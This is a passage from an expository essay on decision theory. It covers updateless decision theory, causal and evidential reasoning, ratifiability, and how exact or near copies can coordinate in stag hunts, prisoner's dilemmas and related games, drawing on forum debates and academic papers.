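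The two ways of choosing give different answers in another of Dai's examples. The algorithm has $100, and someone tosses a coin. On heads, it is asked for the $100. On tails, a predictor gives it $10,000 if the predictor thinks it would have paid on heads. If the predictor is perfect, then before the toss, an algorithm that would pay on heads can expect to end up with $5,050 on average, while one that would refuse can expect $100. Anyone who sees heads and updates on it will refuse. UDT1.0 pays, because its output on heads also determines what happens on tails.

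Updating isn't what goes wrong for two hunters in identical rooms, because neither has learned anything that distinguishes one possible world from another. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, help to separate the two issues. They compare CDT and EDT with functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT, by the quantity that each maximises:

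| Theory | Quantity |
|---|---|
| **CDT** | $E[U \mid do(D=d),\, obs]$ |
| **EDT** | $E[U \mid D=d,\, obs]$ |
| **FDT** | $E[U \mid do(\tilde{D}=\tilde{d})]$ |

$D$ is the act, $\tilde{D}$ is the rule that produces the act, and $obs$ is what the agent has observed. "Do" stands for cutting causal arrows, which is how CDT evaluates an act. Unlike the others, FDT leaves out $obs$ and sets the rule instead of the act.

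MacDermott and colleagues show that these differences matter in different problems. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, the predictor puts a million in one box only if it expects the agent to take just that box after seeing the money. CDT and EDT take both boxes, while FDT takes one. They attribute FDT's choice to its leaving out the observation, and note that CDT would also take one box if it did the same. In the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, the result depends on whether setting your rule also sets your twin's. It does if the rule is a piece of logic that both of you run, but not if it is a physical thing in your own head. The same is true of the stag hunt, where a causal hunter who merely stopped updating would still hold the copy's act fixed and could still settle on hare.

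### Copies who have to choose differently

Early in 2010 Dai found a game that UDT1.0 couldn't solve. In it, you learn that you have just been copied, and that one copy is numbered 1 and the other 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

Suppose your number is 1. UDT1.0's evaluation of A depends on what returning A on input 1 implies about the output on input 2. It might imply that copy 2 also chooses A. By symmetry, choosing B would then imply that copy 2 chooses B, and both options would seem to be worth nothing. This can't be right, since the copies have a way to win. Alternatively, choosing either option might imply that copy 2 chooses the other. Both options then seem to be worth $10, so you may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so you both get nothing.

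Looking at whole policies makes the problem easy:

| Policy | On input 1 | On input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | $0 |
| 2 | B | B | $0 |
| 3 | A | B | $10 |
| 4 | B | A | $10 |

Dai's revised theory, UDT1.1, starts by putting the input aside. The agent goes through all the policies, finds the best one and only then looks up what that policy prescribes for the input it received. McAllister writes the value of a policy $f$ as

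$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

The formula has no $X$ in it, so both copies do the same calculation and find that policies 3 and 4 tie. Any fixed rule can break the tie, as long as both copies use it. If the rule is to take whichever policy comes first in the list, both select policy 3. Each copy then looks up its own entry in that policy, so copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

Readers of Dai's post disputed whether UDT1.0 fails here. Tyrrell McAllister pointed out that it wins with a suitable mathematical intuition, such as one on which copy 2 chooses B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 1 chooses A whatever copy 2 does. Vladimir Nesov replied that this was cheating, because one can make an algorithm choose anything by picking its beliefs, and that the real task is to explain how it would arrive at those beliefs.

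McAllister then tried to derive the beliefs from general conditions. The algorithm should be certain what will follow from each output, right about the output it actually gives, and right about what would happen if one copy's output changed and the other's stayed the same. In Dai's game, only winning beliefs meet these conditions. If both copies chose A, each would correctly believe that it could get $10 by switching to B, so it would switch.

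McAllister's conditions help much less in the stag hunt. Two numbered hunters who both hunt hare can be certain, correctly, that the total is 6. They can also correctly believe that it would fall to 3 if one of them switched alone. These beliefs meet all of the conditions and keep both hunters hunting hare. Requiring each copy to be right about what would happen if it alone changed its act rules out everything except equilibria, and both copies hunting hare is an equilibrium.

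### What the stag hunt requires

UDT1.0 is enough to coordinate exact copies who receive the same input. They have only one output to choose, so choosing the best act is equivalent to choosing the best policy.

If the doors are numbered, the answer depends on what UDT1.0 believes about its output on the other number. Suppose it cares about the total catch and thinks the other hunter will match its act with probability $q$, whichever act that is. Then stag is worth $3 + 5q$ and hare is worth $3 + 3q$, so it hunts stag if there is any chance of a match. But if the hunter in room 1 thinks the hunter in room 2 will hunt hare regardless, stag is worth 3 and hare 6, so it hunts hare. A copy in room 2 with the corresponding belief about room 1 also hunts hare, and both beliefs turn out to be true. UDT1.1 doesn't need such a belief, because it compares the totals for the four policies, which are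 8, 3, 3 and 6. Both hunters therefore look up "stag".

The same thing can happen to a single agent with no real copy. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows you the result and asks whether you want $10 or $20. They also simulate what you would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and you get nothing if the two answers differ. Taking $20 on both results is best, and UDT1.1 always does this. But if you run UDT1.0 and are more than 2/3 confident that you would have said $10 on the other result, regardless of what you say on this one, you will ask for $10.

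### Choosing an equilibrium or being able to reach it

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, and Abram Demski disagreed about what UDT1.1 adds. Demski saw it as a way to select the best equilibrium, while Slepnev thought it made more equilibria reachable. Slepnev offered two games to show that these are different things. In both, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons.

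In the first game, two copies each win $200 if both press button 2, $100 if both press button 1, and nothing if they press different buttons. Both pressing 1 and both pressing 2 are equilibria, so the copies need a way to select the better one. Slepnev says UDT1.0 can already select it.

In the second game, an experimenter tells each person which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. If both obey, they win $500 each. If only one obeys, they win $100 each, and if neither does, they win nothing. Slepnev says this game needs UDT1.1, even though obeying is better whatever the other person does, which leaves only one equilibrium.

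He had in mind a kind of UDT that acts only on what it can prove. On receiving an input, his version of UDT1.0 looks for proofs of statements like "if all my instances that receive this input press button 2, I get $200". In the first game such a proof is easy to find, since Alice and Bob receive the same input. In the second, Alice might hear "press 1" while Bob hears "press 2". She can't easily prove what she will win if everyone who hears "press 1" obeys, because that depends on what people do when they hear "press 2". UDT1.1 looks for proofs about whole policies, and it can prove that always obeying wins $500.

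Demski was thinking of an algorithm that works with probabilities. It would obey in the second game unless its own obedience lowered the probability it assigned to the other player obeying, so he didn't see why the game needed UDT1.1. He suspected that UDT1.0 solves the first game only because we assume that it assigns the right correlations, which nothing in the theory ensures. He also pointed to Taylor's theorem. In Taylor's setting, the best policies are always equilibria, so searching for the best policy can count as selecting among them.

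Demski and Slepnev also disagreed about the tie-break in Dai's game. Demski suggested that breaking ties in a shared way was more or less UDT1.1. Slepnev answered with a variant in which both copies prefer one of the two winning outcomes. That removes the tie, but his version of UDT1.0 still can't prove what either option is worth. He accepted that the distinction might blur for an algorithm that works with probabilities, and said nobody could tell until someone had formalised mathematical intuition.

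The stag hunt in identical rooms has the same structure as Slepnev's first game, and he seems right about it. Demski's doubt about correlations has little force when both choices are the output of one algorithm on one input, because doubting that they match would mean doubting that a function has a single value for a given input. Demski's description fits better when the doors are numbered. A UDT1.0 hunter that reasons with probabilities can then reach either equilibrium, depending on its beliefs, and the search over policies makes it choose stag. For Slepnev's proof-seeking hunter, the same search also makes the stag outcome reachable.

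### Dai's ranking

Demski had once summed up the relations between these theories in an equation: CDT with SIA equals EDT with SSA, which equals UDT1.0. In his view, UDT1.1 was CDT with SIA plus the ability to coordinate. Dai objected that the theories differ in how well they coordinate, and ranked them:

$$\text{UDT1.0} > \text{EDT+SSA} > \text{CDT+SIA}$$

Causal decision theory with the self-indication assumption can fail to coordinate even agents who make the same observation, as it does when the driver in Dai's example always exits. Evidential decision theory with the self-sampling assumption can coordinate those agents, but not agents who make different observations. Dai thought the updateless theory UDT1.0 could probably coordinate some agents who make different observations, though the numbered copies in his own example needed UDT1.1.

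The lower half of the ranking follows from Oesterheld and Taylor's results. A policy passes the test for EDT with SSA only if no change of any size to its response to any one observation would improve it. Since this rules out small improvements, the policy also passes the test for CDT with SIA. The converse is false, because always exiting passes the test for CDT with SIA but not the one for EDT with SSA. For numbered hunters who care about the total catch, hunting hare in both rooms passes both tests.

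UDT1.0 is less certain to belong at the top, as Dai's "probably" suggests. If its beliefs about its other outputs are bad enough, it keeps choosing hare behind numbered doors. In Slepnev's second game, two CDT agents would obey and collect $500 each, while his proof-seeking UDT1.0 would find no proof to act on.

Demski accepted Dai's objection and added notes to his post saying that the equations were wrong. He had already written in the post that the optimal UDT policies are more accurately described as a subset of the policies that CDT with SIA can follow.

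## Where the updateless remedy stops working

When two numbered hunters run UDT1.1 and care about the total catch, each lists the same four policies, gives them the same scores and finds that the best one tells it to hunt stag. This works because they run the same program, so choosing a policy settles what happens in both rooms. They must start with the same prior and the same goal, or they might disagree about which policy is best, and they need enough time to compare whole policies before they act. Exact copies in a small game meet these conditions, but most pairs of agents don't.

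### Different updateless agents

Suppose different people built the two hunters. Both hunters are updateless, but their programs and priors differ. Each can now choose a policy only for its own room, and to do so it needs a prior probability $p$ that the other will hunt stag. A selfish hunter chooses stag only if $p$ is above 3/4, as under CDT. If each hunter assigns $p = 0.6$, both hunt hare.

Abram Demski argued in 2019 that UDT has no general way around this. A single agent can coordinate its decision points because it reasons from one prior at all of them, but Demski saw no good reason to expect two agents to share a prior. He attributed the similarity of people's beliefs to their long experience of the same world, but an updateless agent sets its experience aside when it picks a policy. He compared UDT to moral theories in which people choose rules from behind a veil of ignorance, without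 knowing who they will be. If everyone really is ignorant, they don't know how to construct the same veil.

His argument has more force in games where the players want different things. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can go straight or swerve:

| | Other goes straight | Other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **You go straight** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **You swerve** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

An updateless driver does well here against an ordinary one who can work out its policy. Its policy is to go straight, and the other driver swerves because it gets 1 for swerving and 0 for crashing. Two updateless drivers can't both move first. Demski compared their position to writing decisions on slips of paper with no peeking. Going straight is better if the other driver is more than 50% likely to swerve, so if each driver's prior gives the other a 60% chance of swerving, both go straight and crash.

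The 2023 post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes the same point about agents who refuse to let their demands depend on each other's. It adds that two agents can share a decision theory without sharing a decision procedure. They may model the problem differently, notice different evidence about each other or use different calculation shortcuts.

The post gives more reason for hope about stag hunts, where the players agree on which outcome is best. Each can commit to hunting stag if and only if the other does too. Followers of CDT can also commit this way if they can read each other's programs and bind themselves before they act, but hunters in sealed rooms can't.

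Exact copies running UDT1.1 avoid the crash in Chicken even if they are selfish, because each chooses a policy before looking at the number on the door. If the prior makes each copy equally likely to be either driver, the best policy is the one with the highest average payoff for the two, which is for both to swerve. So the copies can want different things once they know their numbers, as long as they agree about policies from the standpoint of the prior.

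Demski also thought that updateless agents were at a disadvantage because ordinary agents can use past experience to guess what others will do. But a policy can respond to a record just as an agent who updates would, as Dai's urn example showed. An updateless hunter would adopt the policy "hunt stag if nearly all earlier hunters did" if, under its prior, earlier hunters' choices were evidence about later ones. It loses nothing by this in a stag hunt, but in Chicken it may prefer a policy that ignores the record, so that others can't push it into swerving by building a reputation for going straight.

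Learning doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium have them repeat the game, in reality or in imagination, and repeated games have many equilibria, some of them very bad. Demski's best model of cooperation between updateless agents uses programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will. He found that this worked much like the familiar repeated-game strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then never cooperating again. He remarked that such methods could be said to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where cooperation is possible but the players still have to avoid the worse equilibrium.

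Vladimir Slepnev replied that no player is best at every multiplayer game, because the best way to play depends on who else is playing. He thought UDT had solved part of the problem and that one should try to extend that solution. Demski agreed that no strategy works against everyone. But a single agent has a policy that is best given its uncertainty about the world, and he thought game theory offered nothing as satisfying.

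### Copies that differ slightly

Two agents might share a prior and a goal but run slightly different programs. In the twin prisoner's dilemma of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper that defends FDT, the agent reasons that its twin will make the same choice because the twin runs the same algorithm or "a close approximation" of it. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that a close approximation isn't enough for FDT to cooperate.

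The argument depends on how an updateless agent works out what would follow from its output. FDT usually relies on logical counterfactuals, in which the agent supposes that its algorithm returns a certain output, changes whatever logically depends on that output and holds everything else fixed. An updateless agent could instead use conditional probabilities, as EDT does. The two methods agree about exact copies, since the same output determines what both copies do.

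Real agents can only approximate an ideal theory, probably in different ways. The post describes the ideal as a common ancestor of the two agents' programs. Changing one program's output changes neither the ancestor nor the other program. An agent who reasons by logical counterfactuals therefore treats the other's act as fixed and defects in the prisoner's dilemma. But one program's output is evidence of what the ideal recommends, and so of what the other program will do. An agent who uses conditional probabilities therefore cooperates if the programs are similar enough.

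Suppose that each program gives the ideal's answer 90% of the time and that their errors are independent. Suppose also that neither program knows the ideal's answer and that each thinks the two possibilities equally likely. The programs then match with probability

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs and conditional probabilities, the expected payoff is 1.64 for cooperating and 1.36 for defecting. In the stag hunt, it is 3.28 for stag and 3 for hare. Cooperating and hunting stag have the higher expected payoff only if the programs' answers match more than 75% of the time, so each program must give the ideal's answer at least about 85% of the time.

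An agent that uses logical counterfactuals is in much the same position as a CDT agent. It always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt its choice depends on what it expects the other program to do. In the example, it thinks the other program is 50% likely to hunt stag, so hunting stag has an expected value of 2 and it hunts hare. If it were sure that the ideal recommends stag, it would think the other program was 90% likely to hunt stag and would hunt stag too.

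In the prisoner's dilemma, however, that kind of certainty makes defecting the better choice, even by conditional probabilities. If an agent is sure that the ideal recommends cooperating, it learns nothing more about the other program from its own output, and the other program will cooperate 90% of the time whatever the agent does. The post allows for this by requiring that nothing the agent knows "screens off" the correlation. But a program that can follow the argument for cooperating may well know what the ideal recommends in such a simple game.

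The two programs might be the same, in which case the agent's output would settle both acts, even under logical counterfactuals. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, the agent would cooperate only if it thought the programs were more than 50% likely to be the same. According to the post, the probability is probably far too low, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory and even the smallest difference would break the link between the two acts.

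Another reply is that agents may follow the ideal exactly on easy problems and approximate it only on hard ones. According to the post, both agents would then have to agree exactly on which problems are easy. This condition is so strict because the post treats a decision theory as one enormous table of situations and acts, so a difference in any row makes it a different theory. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* requires two agents to share only the algorithm that makes the decision, which is much smaller than a whole mind. They could make the same choice in a simple game even if they would draw different pictures when asked. This seems the better view of the stag hunt, since two otherwise different programs could easily contain the same routine for comparing four policies.

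The post also considers an agent that treats itself as choosing the ideal theory's output because it knows both programs descend from the ideal. This fails in the prisoner's dilemma because, if the other program is going to cooperate on these grounds, the agent can gain by defecting. Both can reason this way, so both defect. The stag hunt creates no such incentive, because an agent who expects the other to hunt stag wants to hunt stag too.

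A critic of the post objected that it took the rules for drawing these diagrams too seriously. The critic argued that an agent adds logical facts to its model of the world because they help it predict what happens when it decides, and that different agents may reasonably draw different models. An agent could then represent two very similar programs as one. This would let near-copies coordinate, but someone still has to decide how similar two programs must be to count as one. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) says FDT picks the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm", which leaves open what counts as an instance. *How counterfactual are logical counterfactuals* says the examples its author has seen cover only exact simulations and complete strangers, leaving it unclear how to treat agents who are vaguely similar.

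Conditional probabilities have problems too. The post accepts that if two agents start from simple principles and refine them separately, instead of approximating a shared ideal, their acts might be too weakly correlated for either method to produce cooperation. It also mentions the Troll Bridge puzzle, where the version that uses logical counterfactuals is usually thought to give the right answer, though the post leaves open what to conclude from the puzzle.

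Agents who can observe how similar they are may not need to resolve these questions. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based Cooperation*, study agents who each see a single number that measures their similarity. They prove that this allows the same cooperative outcomes as letting the agents read each other's programs. An agent can adopt the policy of cooperating only when the number indicates a close match, and an opponent who plans to exploit it risks being detected because its policy is different. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models received signals of this kind, and their responses varied drastically. When asked to judge similarity by reading another model's reasoning, the models systematically rated themselves as highly similar to it, which would be a poor basis for trust if the other model was different.

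### When the label decides what counts as the same act

An agent can safely infer that its exact copy will do what it does, but this assumes we know which acts count as the same. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* shows why that assumption matters. Douglas Hofstadter called players "superrational" if they expect equally rational players to choose as they do in a symmetric game.

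The post compares two games. In the correlation game, two players each choose heads or tails, and each gets 1 if they choose the same side and nothing otherwise. Two exact copies always win. In the anti-correlation game, each gets 1 only if they choose different sides. Exact copies do best by tossing coins, which wins half the time. If their coins always land alike too, they always lose.

Swapping the names "heads" and "tails" for one player turns each of these games into the other, so ordinary game theory treats them as the same game. Superrational players, however, get 1 from the first and at most 1/2 on average from the second. According to the post, the reasoning is correct in both games, and the mistake was to hope that theories of this kind would make game theory neater, since they depend on labels that ordinary game theory can ignore.

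The stag hunt can go wrong in the same way. Suppose each room has two levers marked X and Y. In one room X hunts stag and Y hunts hare, and in the other they do the reverse. The copies know this but can't tell which room they are in. If they pull levers with the same mark, they always hunt different animals, and their average payoff is 1.5. If each tosses its own coin to choose a lever, they hunt stag together a quarter of the time and hare together a quarter of the time, and the average rises to 2.5. That is the best UDT1.1 can do here, and it is less than the 3 they could get by hunting hare if they knew which lever did it. The payoff table is the same as in the original hunt, so it doesn't show that the copies can't tell which lever hunts which animal.

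Readers of the post disagreed about how surprising this should be. One said that two games count as equivalent only if the relabelling preserves everything that matters, including what the players can infer. The author replied that this explained nothing, because the same argument could defend a theory under which the right choice in the prisoner's dilemma depended on sunspots. Another reader pointed out that players who can see their own numbers can win the anti-correlation game, as Dai's numbered copies do. Traffic lights similarly let drivers at a crossroads coordinate on different actions.

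A third reader recognised the two games from distributed computing, the study of how separate processors work together. Getting identical processors to agree and getting them to differ are standard problems there, and nobody expects a method for one to solve the other. The processors can learn to differ if they can toss independent coins and send messages. Each tosses a coin $n$ times, reads the results as a binary number and sends it to the other. Whichever has the smaller number answers 0 and the other answers 1. If the numbers tie, each answers at random. They succeed with a probability of at least

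$$1 - \frac{1}{2^n}$$

so ten tosses each are enough to win more than 99.9% of the time. The author accepted this for copies whose coins are independent. Exact duplicates whose coins also match gain nothing from messages, because each already knows what the other will send. Copies in sealed rooms can't exchange numbers either, so independent coins get them no further than winning half the time.

In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) describes how to construct, for any decision theory, a problem in which some other theory does better. One could object that the two theories did not face equivalent problems. But Skalse warns that a strict enough standard of equivalence would also affect familiar comparisons, including the one between one-boxing and two-boxing theories in Newcomb's problem.

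### Finding the best policy

The numbered hunters have only four policies to compare, but each additional numbered copy with two acts doubles that number. Thirty such copies have $2^{30}$ policies, more than a billion, even if none of them randomises. In some games the best policy is easy to spot without checking them all, but does any method find it quickly in every game?

Computer scientists have studied how hard it is to find the best policy in games of imperfect recall, in which a player forgets things it once knew. Tewolde and colleagues point out that one can treat several instances of the same program as a single player of this kind, because no instance has all the information that the others have. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that a lone player who forgets nothing can find its best policy in a time that grows only as a power of the size of the game. They also gave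 an early proof that the problem is NP-hard for a player who forgets, which means that a fast general method for solving it would also yield fast methods for many other problems that have no known ones.

A policy's value is a polynomial in the probabilities it assigns, like the driver's $4p - 3p^2$. Tewolde and colleagues show that one can turn any polynomial into a game of this kind, so finding the best policy is as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial. The problem is still hard when games are only three moves long, and even when every decision point looks the same to the agent. Under a standard assumption, no general method can get as close as you like to the best value in a reasonable time.

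Local equilibria are easier to find. An agent can look for a policy that satisfies CDT with SIA weights by improving its current policy in small steps, like the driver who learned from repeated trips. This takes a reasonable time if rough accuracy is enough. If the agent needs very high precision, the problem is complete for a class called continuous local search, at least in games where it is easy to find a lower limit on how often the agent makes each observation that it ever makes. Problems in this class may have no fast general solution, but experts don't expect them to be NP-hard.

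EDT with SSA weights doesn't avoid the harder problem. When every decision point looks the same, its equilibria are the *ex ante* optimal policies, so finding an equilibrium is as hard as finding an optimal policy. When no observation can occur twice in the same history, its equilibria are the same as CDT's. Looking for the best CDT equilibrium instead of the best policy doesn't help either, because the best policy is always a CDT equilibrium and is therefore the best one. Tewolde and colleagues prove that even deciding whether some CDT equilibrium reaches a given value is NP-hard.

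Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested how much this matters in practice. They generated 61 problems, some with millions of possible positions, and compared a commercial solver that searches for the best overall policy with several methods that make local improvements. The solver finished on 17 problems, all small, while the local methods could handle far larger ones. The local methods also found the best value in the smaller problems for which the paper lists one.

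Local methods don't always find the best policy. In three random problems with payoffs between 0 and 1, the solver ran out of time but had already found policies worth 0.04 or 0.05 more than the best local method typically reached. The paper also constructs a problem where the local methods all stop at a policy that is arbitrarily bad compared with the best one. The results are encouraging for a programmer who wants a good policy, but an agent that can't check whether a better policy exists has no guarantee that it has found the best one.

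A game can be solved quickly if it has one player, who loses information only by forgetting its own earlier acts. This was the largest class of imperfect-recall games known to be quickly solvable until *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) extended the class. The hunt between numbered copies who share a goal belongs to the older class, because if we treat the two hunters as one agent who acts first in room 1 and then in room 2, the agent forgets only what it did in room 1. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that a single forgetful player always has an EDT equilibrium, but some games with two forgetful players have none. It also shows that telling which games have one is very hard.

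An agent that can't finish the search must choose a policy using what it has worked out so far. Demski saw this as a problem of principle for UDT, because thinking longer means learning the results of more calculations, which is a kind of updating. But an agent that chooses a policy early may rely on poor beliefs. The best theory of mathematical uncertainty he knew of gave almost no guarantees about beliefs formed quickly. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, which applies that theory to decisions, lists the lack of "updatelessness for computations" as one of its two obstacles.

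Exact copies on identical computers at least stop at the same point in the search and choose the same policy, good or bad, but copies on unequal computers may not. In a stag hunt complicated enough to need a long search, the slower copy might run out of time when the best policy it has found is for both to hunt hare, while the faster copy might keep searching and find that both should hunt stag. If the faster copy then assumed that the slower one had reached the same conclusion, it would hunt stag alone and get nothing.

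## Adding a rule for choosing between equilibria

Numbered hunters who compare whole policies choose the stag, but both stag and hare already pass the causal test in this game. A causal theorist could therefore keep the test and add a rule for choosing among the acts that pass it. Arntzenius did this by requiring that no other equilibrium have higher utility, and Schwarz did it for his three pilots. Philosophers have proposed such rules since the 1980s, and game theorists have proposed others.

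### Ranking the ratifiable acts

Let $U_a(b)$ be the causal expected utility of act $b$ for an agent who is sure of doing $a$:

$$U_a(b) = \sum_K P(K \mid a)\,u(b,K)$$

An act $a$ is ratifiable if no alternative $b$ makes $U_a(b)$ greater than $U_a(a)$. These are the values for exact copies in the stag hunt and in Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma:

| The agent is sure it will | Value of that act | Value of the other act | Ratifiable? |
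|---|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 3 | No |
| **Defect** | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?* distinguishes two ways to choose when several acts are ratifiable. The agent can rank the acts by their causal expected utility under its present beliefs, or by $U_a(a)$, the expected utility of each act given that the agent chooses it.

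Ranking the ratifiable options by $U_a(a)$ selects stag in the stag hunt, because stag scores 4 and hare scores 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same rule selects defection. Cooperating would score 2 and defecting 1, but cooperating isn't ratifiable, so the agent never compares the two. A causal theorist who adopts this rule can therefore hunt stag with a copy and still defect against a copy in the prisoner's dilemma.

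In the stag hunt, the rule also agrees with EDT when the copy is imperfect, unless the copy makes the same choice as you less than a quarter of the time. In that case, neither act is ratifiable.

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, ranks ratifiable acts by their expected utility under the agent's present beliefs. Two hunters who each start with probability 1/2 that the other will hunt stag therefore still hunt hare, because hunting hare is ratifiable and looks better given those beliefs.

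Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, objects to Harper's rule with a case from Skyrms called the Nice Demon. A demon who reliably predicts the agent's choice has arranged for option A to pay 1 if he predicted A and option B to pay 2 if he predicted B. A choice that doesn't match the prediction pays nothing. Both options are ratifiable, and Weirich thinks B is clearly the rational choice. But under Harper's rule, an agent who is more than 2/3 confident just before choosing that the demon predicted A will pick A. Weirich says the expected utilities used by the rule are "out of date when a decision is reached", because they leave out what the agent learns by deciding. He allows that A might be reasonable for someone whose thinking takes time, but his argument assumes that thought is instantaneous.

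### When the ratifiable acts are bad or missing

Harper accepts that his rule has nothing to recommend when no act is ratifiable, but he thinks such cases are rare if the agent can randomise. He illustrates this with another of Skyrms's games. You choose one of three shells and keep what is under it. A very good predictor has placed the money as follows:

| | Predicted shell 1 | Predicted shell 2 | Predicted shell 3 |
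|---|---|---|---|
| **You take shell 1** | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| **You take shell 2** | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| **You take shell 3** | $0 | $100 | $20 |

Shell 1 is the only ratifiable shell, but it gets you ten cents when either of the others would get you at least $10. Harper proposes randomising between shells 2 and 3. If you take shell 2 with probability 2/3, and the predictor predicts the shell no better than those odds allow, both shells are worth about $73 and you have no reason to change the odds.

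Weirich wants a rule that also works when the agent can't randomise. He weakens the first step, so that an act fails only if some alternative looks better and no chain of improvements leads back to the act. The agent then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected utility, conditional on choosing that act. In the shell example, choosing either shell 2 or shell 3 makes the other look better, so both survive and the agent takes shell 3 for $20.

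In Button, too, whichever act an agent expects to choose, the other looks better, so neither act fails Weirich's test. Pushing then scores 10 and not pushing scores −1000, so exact duplicates push and collect 10 euros each. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting looks better to an agent who expects to cooperate, and once it expects to defect, it has no reason to switch back, so cooperating fails the test.

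If there are finitely many acts, at least one survives. Starting from an act that fails, we can move to the alternative that defeated it, and repeat this if that one fails too. We can never return to an earlier act, because a route back would have kept that act from failing, so the search must end at an act that survives.

*Problems for Decision Theories* (2008), a blog post about a paper by Andy Egan, discusses a simpler rule that Egan proposed and then rejected. Under this rule, lexical ratificationism, the agent chooses the ratifiable act with the highest evidential value, or follows EDT if no act is ratifiable. The agent hunts stag in the stag hunt, defects in the prisoner's dilemma and pushes in Button.

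Egan rejected the rule of choosing a ratifiable act when there is one because of an example from Anil Gupta. Suppose most people who decide to smoke cigars have a medical condition that makes cigarettes better for them than cigars, and abstaining worse than either. Most people who decide to smoke cigarettes would do better with cigars, and they too would do worst by abstaining. People who decide to abstain are best off abstaining. Abstaining is the only ratifiable act, but it seems absurd to recommend it to someone who is inclined to smoke cigars.

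The post replies that only the final decision, not an inclination towards cigars, is evidence of the condition, so anyone the rule persuades to abstain gains strong evidence that abstaining is best for them. Egan answered that a decision theory should also let us criticise other people's choices, and that it would be bizarre to tell a cigar smoker that they should have abstained when abstaining would probably have harmed them.

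The same contrast arises in the stag hunt. An agent who is persuaded to hunt stag can be confident that its copy is persuaded too, so the advice is good for anyone who takes it. But if both copies have hunted hare, telling one of them that it should have hunted stag means recommending an act that, by causal standards, would have got it nothing. One can sensibly criticise the pair, or the way they both reason, but a causal theorist will find it harder to criticise either hunter's act.

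None of these rules can rescue an outcome that isn't an equilibrium, so identical autopilots that always vote alike when healthy still divert.

### Evidential reasoning in the second step

The score $U_a(a)$ is the one EDT assigns to an act. Mohajeri (2023) makes a general claim of this kind in the title *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*. If the agent may use the evidential score to choose between stag and hare, one might ask why it may not also use it to choose between cooperating and defecting. Weirich (1988), in *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, grants that ranking acts this way takes him outside pure causal decision theory.

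Weirich does not think he has to accept EDT as a result. He starts from the agent's disposition to choose one act or the other, which exists before the choice. In some problems, an act is best only if the agent is disposed to do it, and the disposition is good only if the act is. Holding the disposition fixed while comparing the acts then settles the answer in advance. In the stag hunt, the copy shares your disposition, so holding it fixed at hare guarantees that hare will look best. Weirich would instead compare what follows from a point before the disposition formed. Causal comparisons still come first, so this can never justify an act that fails the causal test.

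Harper offers a different kind of support, though not for this ranking. He points out that ordinary game theory already uses two sorts of supposition. To work out what the other player will do if you choose an act, you reason backwards from your choice to what that player must have expected. To see whether you would gain by switching, you hold that player's act fixed. An agent who calculates $U_a(a)$ uses the first sort only to describe each equilibrium, which it has to do anyway to find the ratifiable acts.

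This is a fair defence of calculating the number, but it doesn't explain why the agent should act on it. An agent that is 50% confident of stag has a causal reason to hunt hare, and the rule overrides that reason. Skyrms (1990) thinks pursuing a ratifiable act clearly can't lead to one that isn't worth choosing. Since hare is ratifiable, a causal theorist needs some further reason to rule it out.

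A small change to the payoffs also makes the combination of steps look odd. Suppose someone who hunts hare while the other hunts stag gets $x$ instead of 3. If $x$ is 3.99, stag is ratifiable, so the copies hunt stag and get 4 each. If $x$ is 4.01, stag is no longer ratifiable, so they hunt hare and get 3 each. Exact copies never receive $x$, yet raising it by 0.02 lowers each copy's payoff by 1. A causal theorist can answer that this is where the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and that CDT has always given weight to outcomes the agent knows won't happen. But that answer may not satisfy someone drawn to the rule because it gets copies the better outcome.

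Choosing may also provide no new evidence. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) discusses Ellery Eells's argument that EDT gives correct advice to a decision maker who properly monitors their deliberation. As *Problems for Decision Theories* explains, someone who can see the beliefs and desires that will cause a choice already has the relevant evidence, so the choice adds none. If that were true of the hunters, $U_a(a)$ would equal the act's value under present beliefs, and the rule would be the same as Harper's. It doesn't seem true of exact copies, because anything that tips one brain towards stag at the last moment also tips the other.

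Schwarz is attracted to the ranking by $U_a(a)$ because it lets the agent go straight to the best equilibrium, whereas Skyrms's deliberators move step by step and may stop at a worse one. He notes the drawback that Skyrms's agents change their beliefs in response to evidence, while an agent who goes straight to an equilibrium seems to change them in some other way. He is also unsure of the rule because it works best if states of indecision count as options, and a problem could attach a severe penalty to indecision. Neither doubt matters much in the stag hunt, because the best ratifiable option is to decide on stag, and an agent who does so then has evidence that its copy has too.

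### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

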